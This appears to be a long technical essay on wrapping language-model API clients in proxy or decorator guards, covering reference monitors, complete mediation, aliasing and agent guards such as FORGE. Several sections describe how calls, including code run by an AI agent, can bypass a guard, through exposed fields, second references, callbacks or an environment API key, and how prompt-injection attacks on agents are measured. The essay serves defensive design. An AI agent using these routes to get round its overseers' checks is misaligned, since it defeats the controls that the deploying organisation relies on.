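# Proxy and decorator wrappers as safety guards on language model calls

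## Wrappers, model calls and fixed checks

In programming, a wrapper is an object that holds another object, offers the same operations and forwards calls to it. Programmers use wrappers to time calls, log them, store answers for reuse and guard the object inside. This kind of guard suits language models, which are systems such as Claude and GPT that take in and produce text. For example, a team that wants to keep customer data from reaching a model can write a wrapper around the object its program uses to call the model, put a check inside, and have the rest of the program use the wrapper.

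The check is then in one place. It is harder to determine whether every call goes through it, and the answer depends on how objects refer to one another.

### Objects, references and interfaces

An object combines data with the procedures that work on it. Lieberman (1986), in *Using Prototypical Objects to Implement Shared Behavior in Object Oriented Systems*, describes objects as filling the roles of both procedures and data in older languages. For example, a bank account object might hold a balance and have operations for deposits and withdrawals.

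Code reaches an object through a reference, which is a value used to locate the object. Copying a reference does not copy the object, so two variables can refer to the same account, and a withdrawal made through one lowers the balance read through the other. In most languages, an object does not store a record of what holds references to it.

An object's interface is the set of operations that other code can call on it. O'Reilly's *Introducing Interfaces*, a chapter from a Java textbook, distinguishes the interface from the implementation, which is the code inside those operations. If two objects have the same interface, calling code can use either one without modification, and all wrapping depends on this.

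### What happens in a model call

Most programs that use a language model call one that runs on a company's servers. They reach it over an API (application programming interface), here a set of network addresses that accept requests in a fixed format.

Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models shows a complete request. It is an ordinary web request with three headers: a secret key that identifies the account, the API version, and the format of the body. The body specifies a model, limits the reply to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and lists the messages so far. The response is structured text containing the reply, an identifier, the reason the model stopped, and the number of tokens used.

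The server does not carry the conversation over from one call to the next. According to Anthropic's *Messages examples*, the program sends the full history every time, and that history may include earlier replies that Claude never gave. A check on the outgoing request can therefore examine the whole conversation.

Few programmers write such requests by hand. They install a client library, a package of code that supplies an object called the client. The client, which is the object a guard wraps, builds the request, sends it and unpacks the answer. Anthropic's *API overview* lists authentication, formatting, retries and error handling as tasks its libraries handle. OpenAI generates its Python library from a machine-readable description of its API and supplies two sorts of client, one that makes the program wait for the answer and one that lets it continue meanwhile. With a library, a model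 call takes one line, such as `client.complete(prompt)`, though the real names are longer.

### Proxy, decorator, adapter, facade

The standard names for wrappers come from *Design Patterns* (Gamma, Helm, Johnson and Vlissides, 1994), a catalogue of recurring designs in object-oriented software. A proxy stands in for another object and controls access to it. It has the same interface as the real object and keeps a reference to it so that it can pass requests on. A virtual proxy delays creating a resource-intensive object until it is needed. A remote proxy stands in for an object in another address space, encoding each request and sending it across, which is close to what a model client already does. A protection proxy, the kind that matters most here, allows or blocks each request.

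*Design Patterns* includes a small protection proxy in Smalltalk, an early object-oriented language. The programmer lists the permitted operations in a set called `legalMessages`. When a call arrives, the proxy forwards it if the operation's name is in the set and otherwise raises an error. Raising the error is itself a call on the proxy, which has no such operation, so it raises another error and loops endlessly unless the programmer copies the error routine into the proxy.

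A decorator also keeps the interface of the object it holds, but its purpose is to add behaviour. Alpert, Brown and Woolf (1997), in *Decorator*, give an example from insurance. A policy object computes how much to reimburse for a claim. If a policyholder's reimbursements are capped, their record holds a `PolicyCap` object, which in turn holds the policy. The `PolicyCap` gets the reimbursement figure from the policy and returns either that figure or the maximum, whichever is smaller. Neither the policy nor the code that pays claims contains any logic for caps.

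`PolicyCap` could be called a decorator, which adds behaviour, or a proxy, which controls access. The code doesn't show which, since a protection proxy "might be implemented exactly like a decorator", according to the catalogue. The two patterns differ in the programmer's purpose. That difference hardly affects whether a check always runs, so this section calls both "wrappers".

Adapters and facades differ in structure from proxies and decorators. An adapter changes the interface, for example by making a client written for one company's API look like another's so that a program can switch suppliers. A facade offers a simpler interface, such as a single operation `summarise(file)` that hides the work of splitting a document, calling the model on each part and joining the results. Either can contain a check, but code written for the original object has to change before it can use them.

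### A guarded model

Take a bank whose account numbers have eight digits and which does not want those numbers to reach an outside company's model or to turn up in its replies. A programmer writes this:

```
class GuardedModel:
    def __init__(self, inner):
        self.inner = inner

    def complete(self, prompt):
        if has_account_number(prompt):
            raise Refused("account number in prompt")
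        reply = self.inner.complete(prompt)
        if has_account_number(reply):
            raise Refused("account number in reply")
        return reply

model = GuardedModel(Client(api_key))
```

The first operation, `__init__`, runs once, when the program creates the wrapper, and stores a reference to the real client as `inner`. The second, `complete`, has the same name and takes the same input as the client's own method. It searches the prompt for eight digits in a row and, if it finds them, raises an error without sending the prompt. Otherwise it forwards the prompt to the client, searches the reply in the same way, and returns it. The last line creates a client and immediately wraps it.

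`GuardedModel` is a protection proxy in purpose, though an unusual one because it checks only the text. In *Design Patterns*, a protection proxy checks whether the caller has permission to make the request.

The technique of running code before and after an operation is older than the catalogue. *Wrappers to the Rescue*, a study of wrappers in Smalltalk, traces "before" and "after" methods to Flavors and Loops, two early object systems for Lisp.

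### Forwarding and delegation

Inside an operation, `self` means the object on which the operation is running. When one object passes a call to another, the programmer or the language has to define what `self` means in the receiving object's operation.

Lieberman illustrates delegation with pens that draw on a screen. A prototype pen sits at x = 200, y = 50 and has the drawing code. A second pen stores only its own, different x and relies on the prototype for everything else. When the program tells the second pen to draw, that pen passes the message to the prototype, whose code should use the second pen's x. Lieberman argues that the message must therefore carry the object that first received it, and that the prototype's code must go back to that object for any value or further operation it needs. Under delegation, `self` still means that first object. Under forwarding, `self` means the object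 that receives the call at the end, so the prototype would draw from x = 200.

*Generic wrappers* (Büchi and Weck, 2000) treats the choice between forwarding and delegation as one of the main decisions in adding wrappers to a language, in this case Java. Ordinary calls in Java and Python forward, and so does `GuardedModel`. Once `self.inner.complete(prompt)` is running, `self` means the client, which has no reference back to the wrapper. Programmers often say "delegate" for both, as Alpert and colleagues do of their decorators, so the word's use in a library's documentation is poor evidence of which one the code does.

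### Fixed checks and learned guards

The search for eight digits is a fixed check, meaning ordinary code, written by a person, that gives the same verdict on the same input. The `legalMessages` list and a limit on prompt length are also fixed checks. A learned guard is a trained model that classifies inputs or outputs as acceptable or unacceptable. The origin of the rule distinguishes the two better than repeatability does, since a trained classifier whose parameters no longer change may also give the same verdict on the same input. A person wrote the fixed check's rule as readable code, whereas the learned guard's rule came from training data and has no such text.

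Learned guards in wrappers are not new. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (2023) describes SPROUT, a wrapper for classifiers of images and tables. A detector receives the input together with the classifier's answer and judges whether the answer is a mistake. If so, the wrapper withholds it. Write ε for the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong and ε_w for the share where a wrong answer still gets out past the wrapper. The wrapper has then caught

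φ_m = ε − ε_w

of the mistakes. It may also withhold some correct answers, and these are the price. Suppose a classifier errs on 10% of inputs, and the detector stops seven of those ten points along with five points' worth of good answers. The surrounding system then gets 85% correct answers, 3% wrong ones and, 12% of the time, nothing. (The figures are invented; the formula is SPROUT's.)

In a second case, *Dirichlet uncertainty wrappers for actionable algorithm accuracy accountability and auditability* (2019) puts a deep-learning wrapper around a text classifier whose workings and training data the user doesn't know. The wrapper estimates how uncertain each answer is and rejects the most uncertain ones.

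In both, the wrapper can be plain code with a trained model inside it. The bank could do the same by replacing `has_account_number` with a classifier trained on examples of private data, and no other line of `GuardedModel` would change. The two kinds of guard therefore share every weakness that comes from the wrapping. A call that bypasses the wrapper also bypasses the check inside it, however good that check is. Fixed checks make a clearer test case, because when one fails to stop something, it is usually easy to tell whether the rule was wrong or never ran.

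### Safeguards around machine-learning models

Machine-learning engineers took up the idea before language models were in wide use. In *Studying Software Engineering Patterns for Designing Machine Learning Systems*, Washizaki, Uchida and colleagues (2019) asked more than 760 developers at Japanese companies how they designed such systems. Only nine answered, too few to support firm conclusions. Most of them worked ad hoc, and those who used patterns named general ones such as those of Gamma and colleagues. The paper's literature search found 33 architecture and design patterns, including "Wrap Black-Box Packages into Common APIs" and "Isolate and Validate Output of Model".

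The closest ancestor of `GuardedModel` is "Encapsulate ML Models Within Rule-base Safeguards", a pattern that Washizaki, Khomh and colleagues (2020) describe in *Software Engineering Patterns for Machine Learning Applications (SEP4MLA)* and credit to a 2018 paper by Kläs and Vollmer. Nobody can guarantee that a learned model is correct, so a system that acts on its answers without asking a person is dangerous. The pattern therefore encloses the model in deterministic rules that people can verify. A car that recognises traffic signs with a learned model could compare the result with its GPS position, or slow down to gain time for more images. A health adviser that adapts to its user could come to treat a slowly developing illness as normal, but a rule with fixed limits drawn from general medical knowledge would stop the bad advice.

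Washizaki and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguard works for dangers people are aware of without fully understanding, and does not apply to dangers nobody has thought of. Their design also requires two things that `GuardedModel` lacks. The rules sit behind a facade that belongs to the application, so they can take into account the consequences of a wrong answer, and the model must supply a trustworthy estimate of its own uncertainty with each answer. The reply in Anthropic's printed example contains no such estimate, so a guard on this kind of model call has little besides the text to check.

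In *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, Kläs and Sembach (2019) enclose an existing model in a wrapper that estimates how likely each answer is to be wrong, again with traffic signs as the test. They identify three sources of error: the model fits its data imperfectly, the input is poor (such as an image from a dirty lens), or the situation lies outside what the model was built for. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) defines uncertainty as the probability that the answer is incorrect, and a dependable estimate as an upper bound on that probability that holds at a confidence level the user chooses. The bounds come from decision trees learned from data, so these wrappers too have a learned component. The wrappers supply only the estimate, so a separate rule must determine whether an uncertainty of, say, 4% should block an answer.

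### Why engineers like wrapping

A proxy is convenient because, as the software-architecture site arc42 points out, neither the calling code nor the real object has to change. If the bank's program calls `model.complete` in forty places, the programmer edits only the line that creates `model`, and all forty calls go through the check. The client library stays as the supplier shipped it, which makes it easier to update. OpenAI offers a guarded client that works on the same principle, as a drop-in replacement for its ordinary one.

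Wrappers can also be stacked, since each has the same interface as the object it holds. Their order matters, as Alpert and colleagues found with borders and scroll bars. A logging wrapper placed outside `GuardedModel` records every prompt, including the refused ones with their account numbers, while one placed inside records only the prompts that passed.

*Proxy Design Pattern*, a set of lecture slides from Brigham Young University, states the usual assumption that calling code gets a reference to the proxy instead of the real object, so all its operations on the object pass through the proxy. A safety guard needs every operation to pass through it, but the pattern relies on the programmer to give the calling code only the proxy and does not enforce this. Security engineers require more of a reference monitor, a checking mechanism that is always invoked, tamper-proof and small enough to verify.

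## What it means for every call to be checked

The reference monitor comes from a study for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The danger was that a user with a legitimate account could write a program to read files above their clearance. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed that whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, a mechanism should first check the attempt against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do.

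Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since a check that users can alter protects nothing. It must always run. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works or always runs.

GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time, failed all three. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program called the supervisor, the privileged core of the system, which mostly ran with that confinement switched off, so the check did not always run. Even if the supervisor itself counted as the check, it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Several teams had also broken into the system.

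Anderson added that if some programs may skip the mechanism, they count as part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. `GuardedModel`, at about a dozen lines, seems small enough to verify, but the guard also includes any code in the bank's program that can reach the client without the wrapper, which is the whole program if all of its code can do so.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) gave the requirement that every access to every object be checked its usual name, complete mediation. They were wary of reusing the result of an earlier check because permissions can change in the meantime. A wrapper that stores replies for reuse has this problem. If a bank tightens its rules on Monday, a reply stored on Sunday has been checked only against the old ones.

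Their principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should refuse whatever its rules do not expressly permit. If a list of permissions mistakenly blocks something legitimate, someone soon complains, but perhaps nobody notices when a list of prohibitions lets through something it should have blocked. The `legalMessages` set in *Design Patterns* is a list of permissions. `GuardedModel` uses a prohibition instead, passing every prompt in which it does not find eight digits. This is hard to avoid with free text, since nobody can list all the acceptable prompts.

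When the check itself breaks down, there is a similar choice between letting the call through (failing open) and refusing it (failing closed). `GuardedModel` fails closed, because a crash in `has_account_number` also ends `complete`.

### Paths from callers to the model

A graph makes complete mediation exact. Let every piece of code that might call the model be a node, and let M be the node for the model together with its client. Draw an arrow from A to B if A can call B, whether or not it ever does. A wrapper G gives complete mediation only if

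every path from a caller to M passes through G.

This can be tested by deleting G and checking whether any caller can still reach M, which is quick even for a large graph. Building the graph is harder, because objects don't contain a list of the references to them and a running program constantly creates new ones.

Suppose the bank has three callers. `chat` answers customers, `report` writes a nightly digest, and `summarise` condenses letters of complaint. All three hold the wrapper. The letters are long and calls on them sometimes time out, so before the wrapper existed a programmer wrote a retry helper, R, which sends a prompt again. R still has its own client:

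```
chat      → G → M
report    → G → M
summarise → G → M
summarise → R → M
```

With G deleted, `chat` and `report` can no longer reach the model, but `summarise` can, through R.

`summarise` turns to R only after a failure, but this gap is still serious if any error counts as a failure. When G finds an account number in a letter, it raises an error. `summarise` treats the error like a timeout and passes the letter to R, which sends it to the model without a check. Every letter that G refuses is therefore sent anyway. A test with ordinary letters and a good connection would not reveal the problem.

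The programmer can repair the graph by passing R the wrapper instead of the client, which makes the path `summarise` → R → G → M. G then blocks the letter on every attempt. Alternatively, the programmer can move the retrying inside the wrapper, so that only G calls R.

### The argument for the guarantee

Even when every path goes through G, a call may pass through the wrapper without meeting the check inside it, or may meet the check at the wrong moment. What the bank wants is that no text its policy forbids passes from a caller to the model, or from the model to a caller. That follows from five premises:

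1. Exclusive route: callers can reach the model only through the wrapper.
2. Full coverage: every operation of the wrapper that reaches the model runs the check.
3. Binding check: the check sees what the wrapper really sends or returns, and its verdict takes effect first.
4. Tamper resistance: callers cannot alter, replace or switch off the check.
5. Correct check: the check's verdict agrees with the policy it is meant to enforce.

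A forbidden text cannot get from a caller to the model. The wrapper is the only route, and each of its operations runs the check. Nobody can have altered the check, so it is the one the bank wrote. It examines the exact text being sent and refuses any forbidden text. The refusal takes effect before anything is sent. The same reasoning applies to replies.

An exclusive route and full coverage together make up complete mediation, Anderson's requirement that the mechanism always run. The mechanism's small size matters because it lets people check whether these premises are true, but it is not itself a premise.

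Each of the five conditions is needed, because a program can meet the other four and still let a forbidden text through. For example, the bank's program, with its retry helper, meets every condition except exclusive route.

A wrapper can have full coverage, meaning that every call goes through it, and still leave some calls unchecked. For example, a programmer might add a `stream` operation to the wrapper that returns the reply piece by piece and forwards prompts without searching them. An account number sent through `stream` would then reach the model.

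A wrapper lacks a binding check if `complete` searches the prompt "Summarise the complaint from {customer}" before replacing `{customer}` with the customer's record. The check's result is correct for the text it examined, but the wrapper sends different text, including a record that was never checked.

Tamper resistance can fail because Python lets code anywhere in the program replace `has_account_number`. For example, a programmer who wants faster tests might have them replace it with a function that always returns `False`. If the replacement stays in place after the tests, `GuardedModel` keeps calling a check that finds nothing.

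A check can run on every call and still be incorrect. If a customer writes the account number as "1234 5678", a check that searches for eight digits in a row misses it because of the space.

### A shared interface supplies none of the premises

It is tempting to think that a wrapper with the same interface as the client has thereby taken the client's place. This class has the same interface too:

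```
class Unguarded:
    def __init__(self, inner):
        self.inner = inner

    def complete(self, prompt):
        return self.inner.complete(prompt)
```

A wrapper can have the same interface as `GuardedModel` and check nothing, so the right interface does not guarantee full coverage or a check that is binding or correct. It also does not guarantee tamper resistance, because an interface does not limit what else callers can change. Whether the wrapper is the exclusive route to the model depends on which code holds a reference to the client, which the interface does not control.

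If anything, a shared interface makes it harder to keep the wrapper as the exclusive route to the model. Suppose someone writes a new feature and passes it `Client(api_key)` where the other features receive `model`. The feature bypasses the wrapper, but it works, every test of its output passes, and no error message appears. Because the client and wrapper are interchangeable, the forty calls in the bank's program could move to the wrapper without edits, and nothing breaks when the wrapper is missing.

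### Aspects, and a proof in two parts

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more careful recent attempts to prove that a guard works. Its system, FORGE, is a guard for agents, which are language models that act by calling tools, such as functions that send email or read files. The agent is now the untrusted caller and the guard protects the tools, but the graph has the same shape, with the tools in place of M.

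FORGE borrows its design from aspect-oriented programming, which Gregor Kiczales and others introduced at Xerox PARC in the late 1990s. Some requirements, such as logging and permission checks, apply in many places in a program. If programmers copy the code to each place, someone eventually adds a new place and forgets to include it. In aspect-oriented programming, the programmer writes the rule once, as an aspect. *Securing AI agents*, which FORGE's developers wrote under the name sasylabs, explains the vocabulary. A join point is a point in the program's execution where extra code can attach, a pointcut selects some of the join points, and the advice is the extra code that runs there. Weaving attaches the advice to the selected points.

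In FORGE the advice is a wrapper, which the weaver puts in place of the function that an agent framework uses to dispatch tool calls. When the agent attempts a call, the wrapper sends the tool, arguments and agent to a monitor and waits for the verdict. It then either forwards the call to the original function or refuses it by returning a tool failure. The monitor's rules can depend on history. For example, one rule blocks an email to an outside address if the email contains secret data and was influenced by untrusted text.

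With `GuardedModel`, the bank's programmer adds a new node to the graph and has to point every caller at it. FORGE's weaver instead puts the wrapper where the old function was, so code that looks up the function by name reaches the wrapper without being changed. The retry helper would have caused less trouble with weaving, unless it had already saved a reference to the original function.

sasylabs divides the proof into two obligations. Pointcut completeness means that every action with an outside effect that the agent may attempt goes through the monitor. Advice correctness means that wherever the advice runs, its decision agrees with the policy.

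Pointcut completeness corresponds to exclusive route and full coverage together. Advice correctness corresponds only partly to correct check. The search for eight digits in a row perfectly implements the rule "no eight digits in a row", but that rule poorly captures what the bank had in mind. FORGE's proof starts from the written policy, and Palumbo and colleagues assume that the policy expresses what the user intended. Neither obligation fully covers binding check, because a decision can be right about the call as described while a different call goes ahead. FORGE's code avoids this by waiting for the verdict and then forwarding the same arguments. Tamper resistance is outside both obligations, and the paper assumes it by declaring the monitor and the inserted code trusted.

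The main theorem concerns the verdict. Let *a* be an action, *F* the facts that the monitor receives about the situation, and *T* the facts that are actually true of it. Then

verdict(*F*, *a*) = verdict(*T*, *a*)

provided that every relevant fact in *F* is true and every relevant true fact is in *F*. The proof is short. *F* and *T* agree on every fact that the rules depend on, and the verdict depends on nothing else. So, in the woven program, no action that the policy denies goes ahead.

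"Action" here means an action that reaches a join point where FORGE has inserted its code. The theorem does not establish that every action reaches one, and the paper relies on engineering for that. FORGE wraps the dispatch functions of several agent frameworks, so wrapping a framework once covers every agent built on it. It also wraps the request operations of `httpx` and `requests`, two Python libraries for web requests, in case a tool's code contacts a server directly. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee does not cover code that opens a raw network connection.

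Its experiments on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text returned by tools contains instructions meant to divert the agent, illustrate the difference. With only the benchmark's own defence, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results, attacks succeeded in 14.1% of runs. Adding FORGE, with a policy that tracks where an action's arguments came from, reduced this to 0.9%, or 0.2% excluding attempts that FORGE blocked but the benchmark still scored as successes. The remaining 0.2% worked through the agent's final written answer, which is not a tool call and which FORGE did not check in this set-up. The agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks with FORGE, 62.5% compared with 83.7% without it.

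### Where the exclusive route comes from

Other recent work also assumes that the checked route is the only one. In *Causality Laundering*, Chinaei (2026) describes the Agentic Reference Monitor, a proxy between an agent and its tools, and claims that it has Anderson's three properties. The argument for complete mediation relies on the paper's deployment model, in which the agent can reach its tools only through the proxy.

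The paper also includes a theorem that, in a graph of data and tool calls, no path leads from untrusted data to an "allow" verdict without passing at least one check. The proof begins with the assertion that no code path bypasses the monitor. Even without that step, the theorem would give little assurance about bypasses, because only the monitor issues verdicts. A call that bypassed it would receive no verdict and so would not contradict the theorem. The monitor's 45 unit tests cover its graph and its decisions, not calls that bypass it. Chinaei concedes later in the paper that complete mediation depends on routing all tool calls through the proxy, which code alone cannot guarantee.

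The paper is mainly about a different limit of guards. The five premises keep forbidden text from passing, but a caller may still learn something from a refusal. For example, if an agent tries to read a protected file and the monitor refuses, the agent can infer that the file exists. It can then email that fact to an attacker without ever having read the file.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is more explicit about its assumptions. It specifies when an action that an AI system proposes, such as a bank transfer, may run, and focuses mostly on what is here called the binding check. Each permission carries a fingerprint computed from the exact action, including the amount and recipient, and works only once, for an action with the same fingerprint. Without this check, someone could get approval for a payment to one person and use it to pay another. In each of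 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same permission at once, and exactly one succeeded.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge, however, that they prove nothing about exclusive route. They list complete mediation, and the exclusion of other ways to produce the same effect, among the assumptions that whoever deploys the system must make true. It seems right to treat these as assumptions, because exclusive route depends on all the code outside the wrapper and cannot be guaranteed by the wrapper's own code.

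### Three kinds of caller

How hard it is to make the premises true depends on who or what is calling. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, observed that systems of the time gave limited protection against accidental violations and virtually none against deliberate ones. A wrapper may likewise be good enough for callers that might bypass it by accident but useless against those that try to.

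Careless programmers bypass the check by accident, typically through a new feature that creates its own client or through a retry helper. A team can prevent many of these mistakes by agreeing that only one file may create a client, searching the code for violations, and reviewing changes. Tests are useful evidence because these mistakes aren't designed to get past them.

The team has probably not read the code of the third-party libraries it installs. A package for processing documents might find the bank's API key in the program's settings, create its own client and call the model without going through the bank's wrapper. The package's author may mean no harm and simply not know about the wrapper or its conventions. FORGE helps here because it wraps web libraries, and a model call is an ordinary web request whichever object sends it. A hostile author is a harder problem. Anderson worried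 that suppliers could build trap doors, or hidden ways past the controls, into software, and concluded that nobody could certify software to be free of them as long as manufacturers maintained it themselves.

The third caller is code that an AI agent writes and runs in the same process as the wrapper. According to Anderson's study, a secure system was feasible on existing machines if users could only send queries to a database, but not if they could write their own programs. An agent that picks tools from a fixed list is like the user who sends queries, and FORGE's guarantee is meant to cover it even if it is hostile. Code that an agent runs inside the process is like a program written by the user, since it can open a network connection, replace the check or look inside the wrapper. It may also run before any person has read it.

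Tests give much less assurance against this caller, because it can search for whatever they missed. Anderson made the same complaint about the "tiger teams" that tested computers by trying to break into them. If a team failed, the system's security was still unknown. In the bank's program the search would be short, because the agent's code can bypass the wrapper by calling `model.inner.complete(prompt)`.

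## Direct access to the wrapped object

The call `model.inner.complete(prompt)` reaches the model without a check because the wrapper stores the client in a field that any caller can read. Hiding the field would help, but other code could still bypass the wrapper if it already holds a reference to the client, because wrapping an object creates a new object and leaves existing references unchanged. For example, if the bank's `report` receives the client when the program starts and a later line wraps the client, calls from `report` still go unchecked.

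### Two names for one client

AxonFlow sells software that checks model calls against an organisation's policies. AxonFlow's *LLM Interceptors*, a page of its documentation, gives a Python set-up whose main lines, slightly shortened, are these:

```
openai = OpenAI()
governed_openai = wrap_openai_client(openai, axonflow)
```

The first line creates an ordinary client, and the second passes it to a function that returns a guarded one. The program now has two names, and a programmer who types the shorter one will get the unguarded client if the function leaves the original unchanged, as `GuardedModel` does. The documentation doesn't specify whether the function alters the original. The page's overview diagram makes it easier to use the wrong name, because it shows a call on `openai` arriving at the wrapper, while in the Python example `openai` is the name of the client. AxonFlow's page for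 its Python package gives a similar set-up, with the names `openai` and `wrapped`.

In the Java version, application code still needs access to the original client, because the programmer writes a small function that calls the client and passes it to AxonFlow's interceptor. The interceptor runs the policy check around that function.

Wrapping the client governs only the calls made through the wrapped client, although AxonFlow says that "all calls are automatically governed" after wrapping. In the Python example, assigning the result to the old name, as in `openai = wrap_openai_client(openai, axonflow)`, would cover more calls, because code that looks up `openai` afterwards would get the guarded client. Code that stored the old reference earlier would still use the unguarded one.

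### Aliasing

Computer scientists call it aliasing when one object has several names, as here. *The Geneva Convention On The Treatment of Object Aliasing* (Hogg, Lea and colleagues, 1991) defines aliasing using access paths, which are sequences of variable names that lead to an object. For example, `client` is a path with one step and `model.inner` is a path with two. An object has an alias, relative to a piece of running code, if that code has two or more paths to it.

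Hogg and colleagues were mainly worried about surprising changes. In their example, a bank customer transfers $100 from one portfolio to another, and the first portfolio's balance doesn't fall. The two portfolios are different objects, but they share one chequing account. Code outside the portfolios can't check for this sharing, because each portfolio hides its account. Hogg and colleagues concluded that the usual claim that objects hide their contents is misleading, because it can be true of a single object without being true of a system of objects.

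A guard can fail even if nothing changes unexpectedly, because a second path to the client is enough to bypass it. The wrapper that `chat` uses and the retry helper that `summarise` uses look like separate objects, and their interfaces don't show whether both reach the same client.

Hogg and colleagues report that finding all the aliases through an exact analysis of a whole program is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. They also expected such an analysis to return "sometimes" more often than not, meaning that two variables refer to the same object on some runs but not on others. That result is often good enough for a compiler, but for a guard it means that some calls may go unchecked.

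They also noticed that popular languages had no way to declare whether an operation "captures" an object, meaning that it keeps a reference to the object after finishing. Python's ordinary function definitions still don't show this, so a programmer who passes the client to a library for one task can't tell from the function's definition whether the library will keep it afterward.

Banning aliases is unrealistic. In *Access contracts*, Voigt (2016) calls aliasing central to object-oriented programming because it lets the parts of a system share objects efficiently. Researchers have instead proposed rules about which aliases a program may create, such as those checked at compile time in *Flexible Alias Protection* (1998).

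### Where a second reference comes from

Hogg and colleagues list the places where an access path can start: the object itself, an object the code has just created, an argument, a result returned by another operation, a global variable, or a local variable that holds any of these. We can use this list to identify five common sources of a second reference in `GuardedModel`.

The bank's programmer wrote `GuardedModel(Client(api_key))`, so no variable in the calling code ever named the client. If someone splits that line in two for readability, the program has one variable for the client and another for the wrapper, as in AxonFlow's example. Deleting the client variable afterwards helps only if nothing copied it first, because `del` removes only the name, as the *Classes* chapter of Python's official tutorial explains.

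Code can also reach the unguarded client through a shared place where the program keeps its objects. Many programs store one client in a global variable that any file can import. Larger programs often use a dependency-injection container, which creates the program's components and passes each one the objects it needs. Suppose the container creates a `Client` and passes it to `GuardedModel`. Both are now registered in the container, so a new feature that lists `Client` as a requirement gets the unguarded one. The order of creation also matters, because a component built before the wrapper existed keeps the object it originally received.

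A caller can bypass a wrapper through an object that a call returns. OpenAI's Python library returns long lists one page at a time and fetches the remaining pages when a program loops over the first, so the page object must have some way to send requests. If a wrapper returns this object unchanged, the caller can use it to contact the server without going through the wrapper. These requests fetch things like lists of training jobs and carry no prompts, so the bank might not mind. Other returned objects can call the model. The library's `with_options` operation returns a client with changed settings, such as a shorter timeout, and OpenAI's own examples use that client to call the model. If the wrapper forwards `with_options` and returns the result unchanged, the caller gets an ordinary client whose model calls bypass the wrapper.

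A wrapper that returns one of the client's methods also gives its caller access to the client. In Python, `client.complete` without brackets is an object that a program can store and call later. According to Python's tutorial, this object contains references to the function and to the object the function works on, which here is the client.

A **callback** is a function that a program gives to a library for the library to run later. Suppose the client lets a program register a callback to run after a timeout, and passes itself to the callback so that the callback can change a setting and try again. The client has no reference to the wrapper, so the callback receives the unguarded client as an ordinary argument, even though the bank's programmer never looked for it. If the callback then resends the letter that timed out, the call bypasses the wrapper, as it did with the retry helper, although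 nobody created a second client.

A program can reach the wrapped object through **a readable field of the wrapper**, such as `inner` in `GuardedModel`. Some suppliers publish such a field on purpose. Vaxelia offers a wrapper that records calls to OpenAI's models for compliance, and its documentation gives `client.raw` as the way to reach the client underneath. The wrapper records only one kind of call, so this field is a convenience for programmers who need the rest of the library. In a wrapper meant to block calls, the same field would be a documented way to bypass the block. Vaxelia does avoid the problem of two names, because the program imports Vaxelia's `OpenAI` class instead of the official one and never has a separate variable for the original client.

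A programmer must remove all five of these sources to make the wrapper the only route to the client. Calls between the client's own operations also bypass the wrapper, because the client makes them directly on itself.

### Python's privacy rules

The obvious fix for the readable field is to make it private. In some languages, code that reads a private field from outside the class won't compile. In Python, privacy is only a convention. A leading underscore, as in `_inner`, marks a name as an internal detail that may change without notice, but code outside the class can still read it. According to Python's tutorial, nothing in the language makes it possible to enforce data hiding.

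Python rewrites a name that starts with two underscores, such as `__inner`, to include the class name, which prevents a clash if a subclass uses the same name for something else. The tutorial describes the rewriting rules as "designed mostly to avoid accidents" and notes that other code can still read or change the variable, though programmers sometimes mistake the rewriting for protection.

OpenAI's library treats names that start with an underscore as private unless its documentation says otherwise, and it documents `_request_id` as public so that programmers can report failed requests. A team that searches its code for underscores to find places where it accesses the wrapped object directly would have to allow for such exceptions.

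Python programmers often wrap a single function instead of a whole object. Leaving out the check on the reply, the bank's guard would look like this:

```
def guarded(function):
    @wraps(function)
    def checked(prompt):
        if has_account_number(prompt):
            raise Refused("account number in prompt")
        return function(prompt)
    return checked
```

`guarded` takes a function that calls the model and returns a new function, `checked`, which runs the search first. The line `@wraps(function)` is good practice because it copies the original's name and description to the new function, so error messages and documentation tools show something useful. Python's official documentation, *functools*, states that `wraps` also automatically adds an attribute, `__wrapped__`, that refers to the original function. One use it gives is bypassing a cache. A programmer may reasonably want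 a fresh answer, but the same attribute also allows code to bypass a safety check. Leaving out `wraps` removes the attribute, but the new function must still hold the original somewhere to call it.

The one exception to this lack of enforcement is a wrapper written as a C extension, which can keep the client out of reach of ordinary Python code. The standard version of Python is written in C, and according to the tutorial, C code can hide an object's details completely and control access to it. Writing such an extension takes far more work than writing a dozen lines of Python, and it protects only the field. Code can still reach the client through the variable, the container, the returned object or the callback.

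### The key as the source of authority

Even if the bank does all of this, so that no code outside the wrapper can reach the client object, other code may still be able to call the model by creating another client.

OpenAI's library makes it easy to bypass a guard. If the programmer doesn't supply an API key, the library looks for one in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system keeps for each running program. OpenAI recommends storing the key in a settings file that loads into the environment, so that the key doesn't end up in shared source code. This is good advice, but it also means that the line `client = OpenAI()`, placed anywhere in the program, creates a working client with no guard.

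The company's server receives no information about the wrapper. It checks the key sent with each request, so any object that sends a valid key can use the model.

This can be put in terms of sets. Let *R* be the code that can reach the client object, and *K* the code that can obtain the key and open a network connection. Leaving aside the wrapper and the client themselves, the code that can call the model without a check is

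*R* ∪ *K*,

which means everything in either set. The wrapper is the exclusive route only if this combined set contains no callers. Underscores, careful construction and C extensions all make *R* smaller. If the key is in the environment and network access is unrestricted, *K* is the whole program, and the union stays the same however small *R* becomes.

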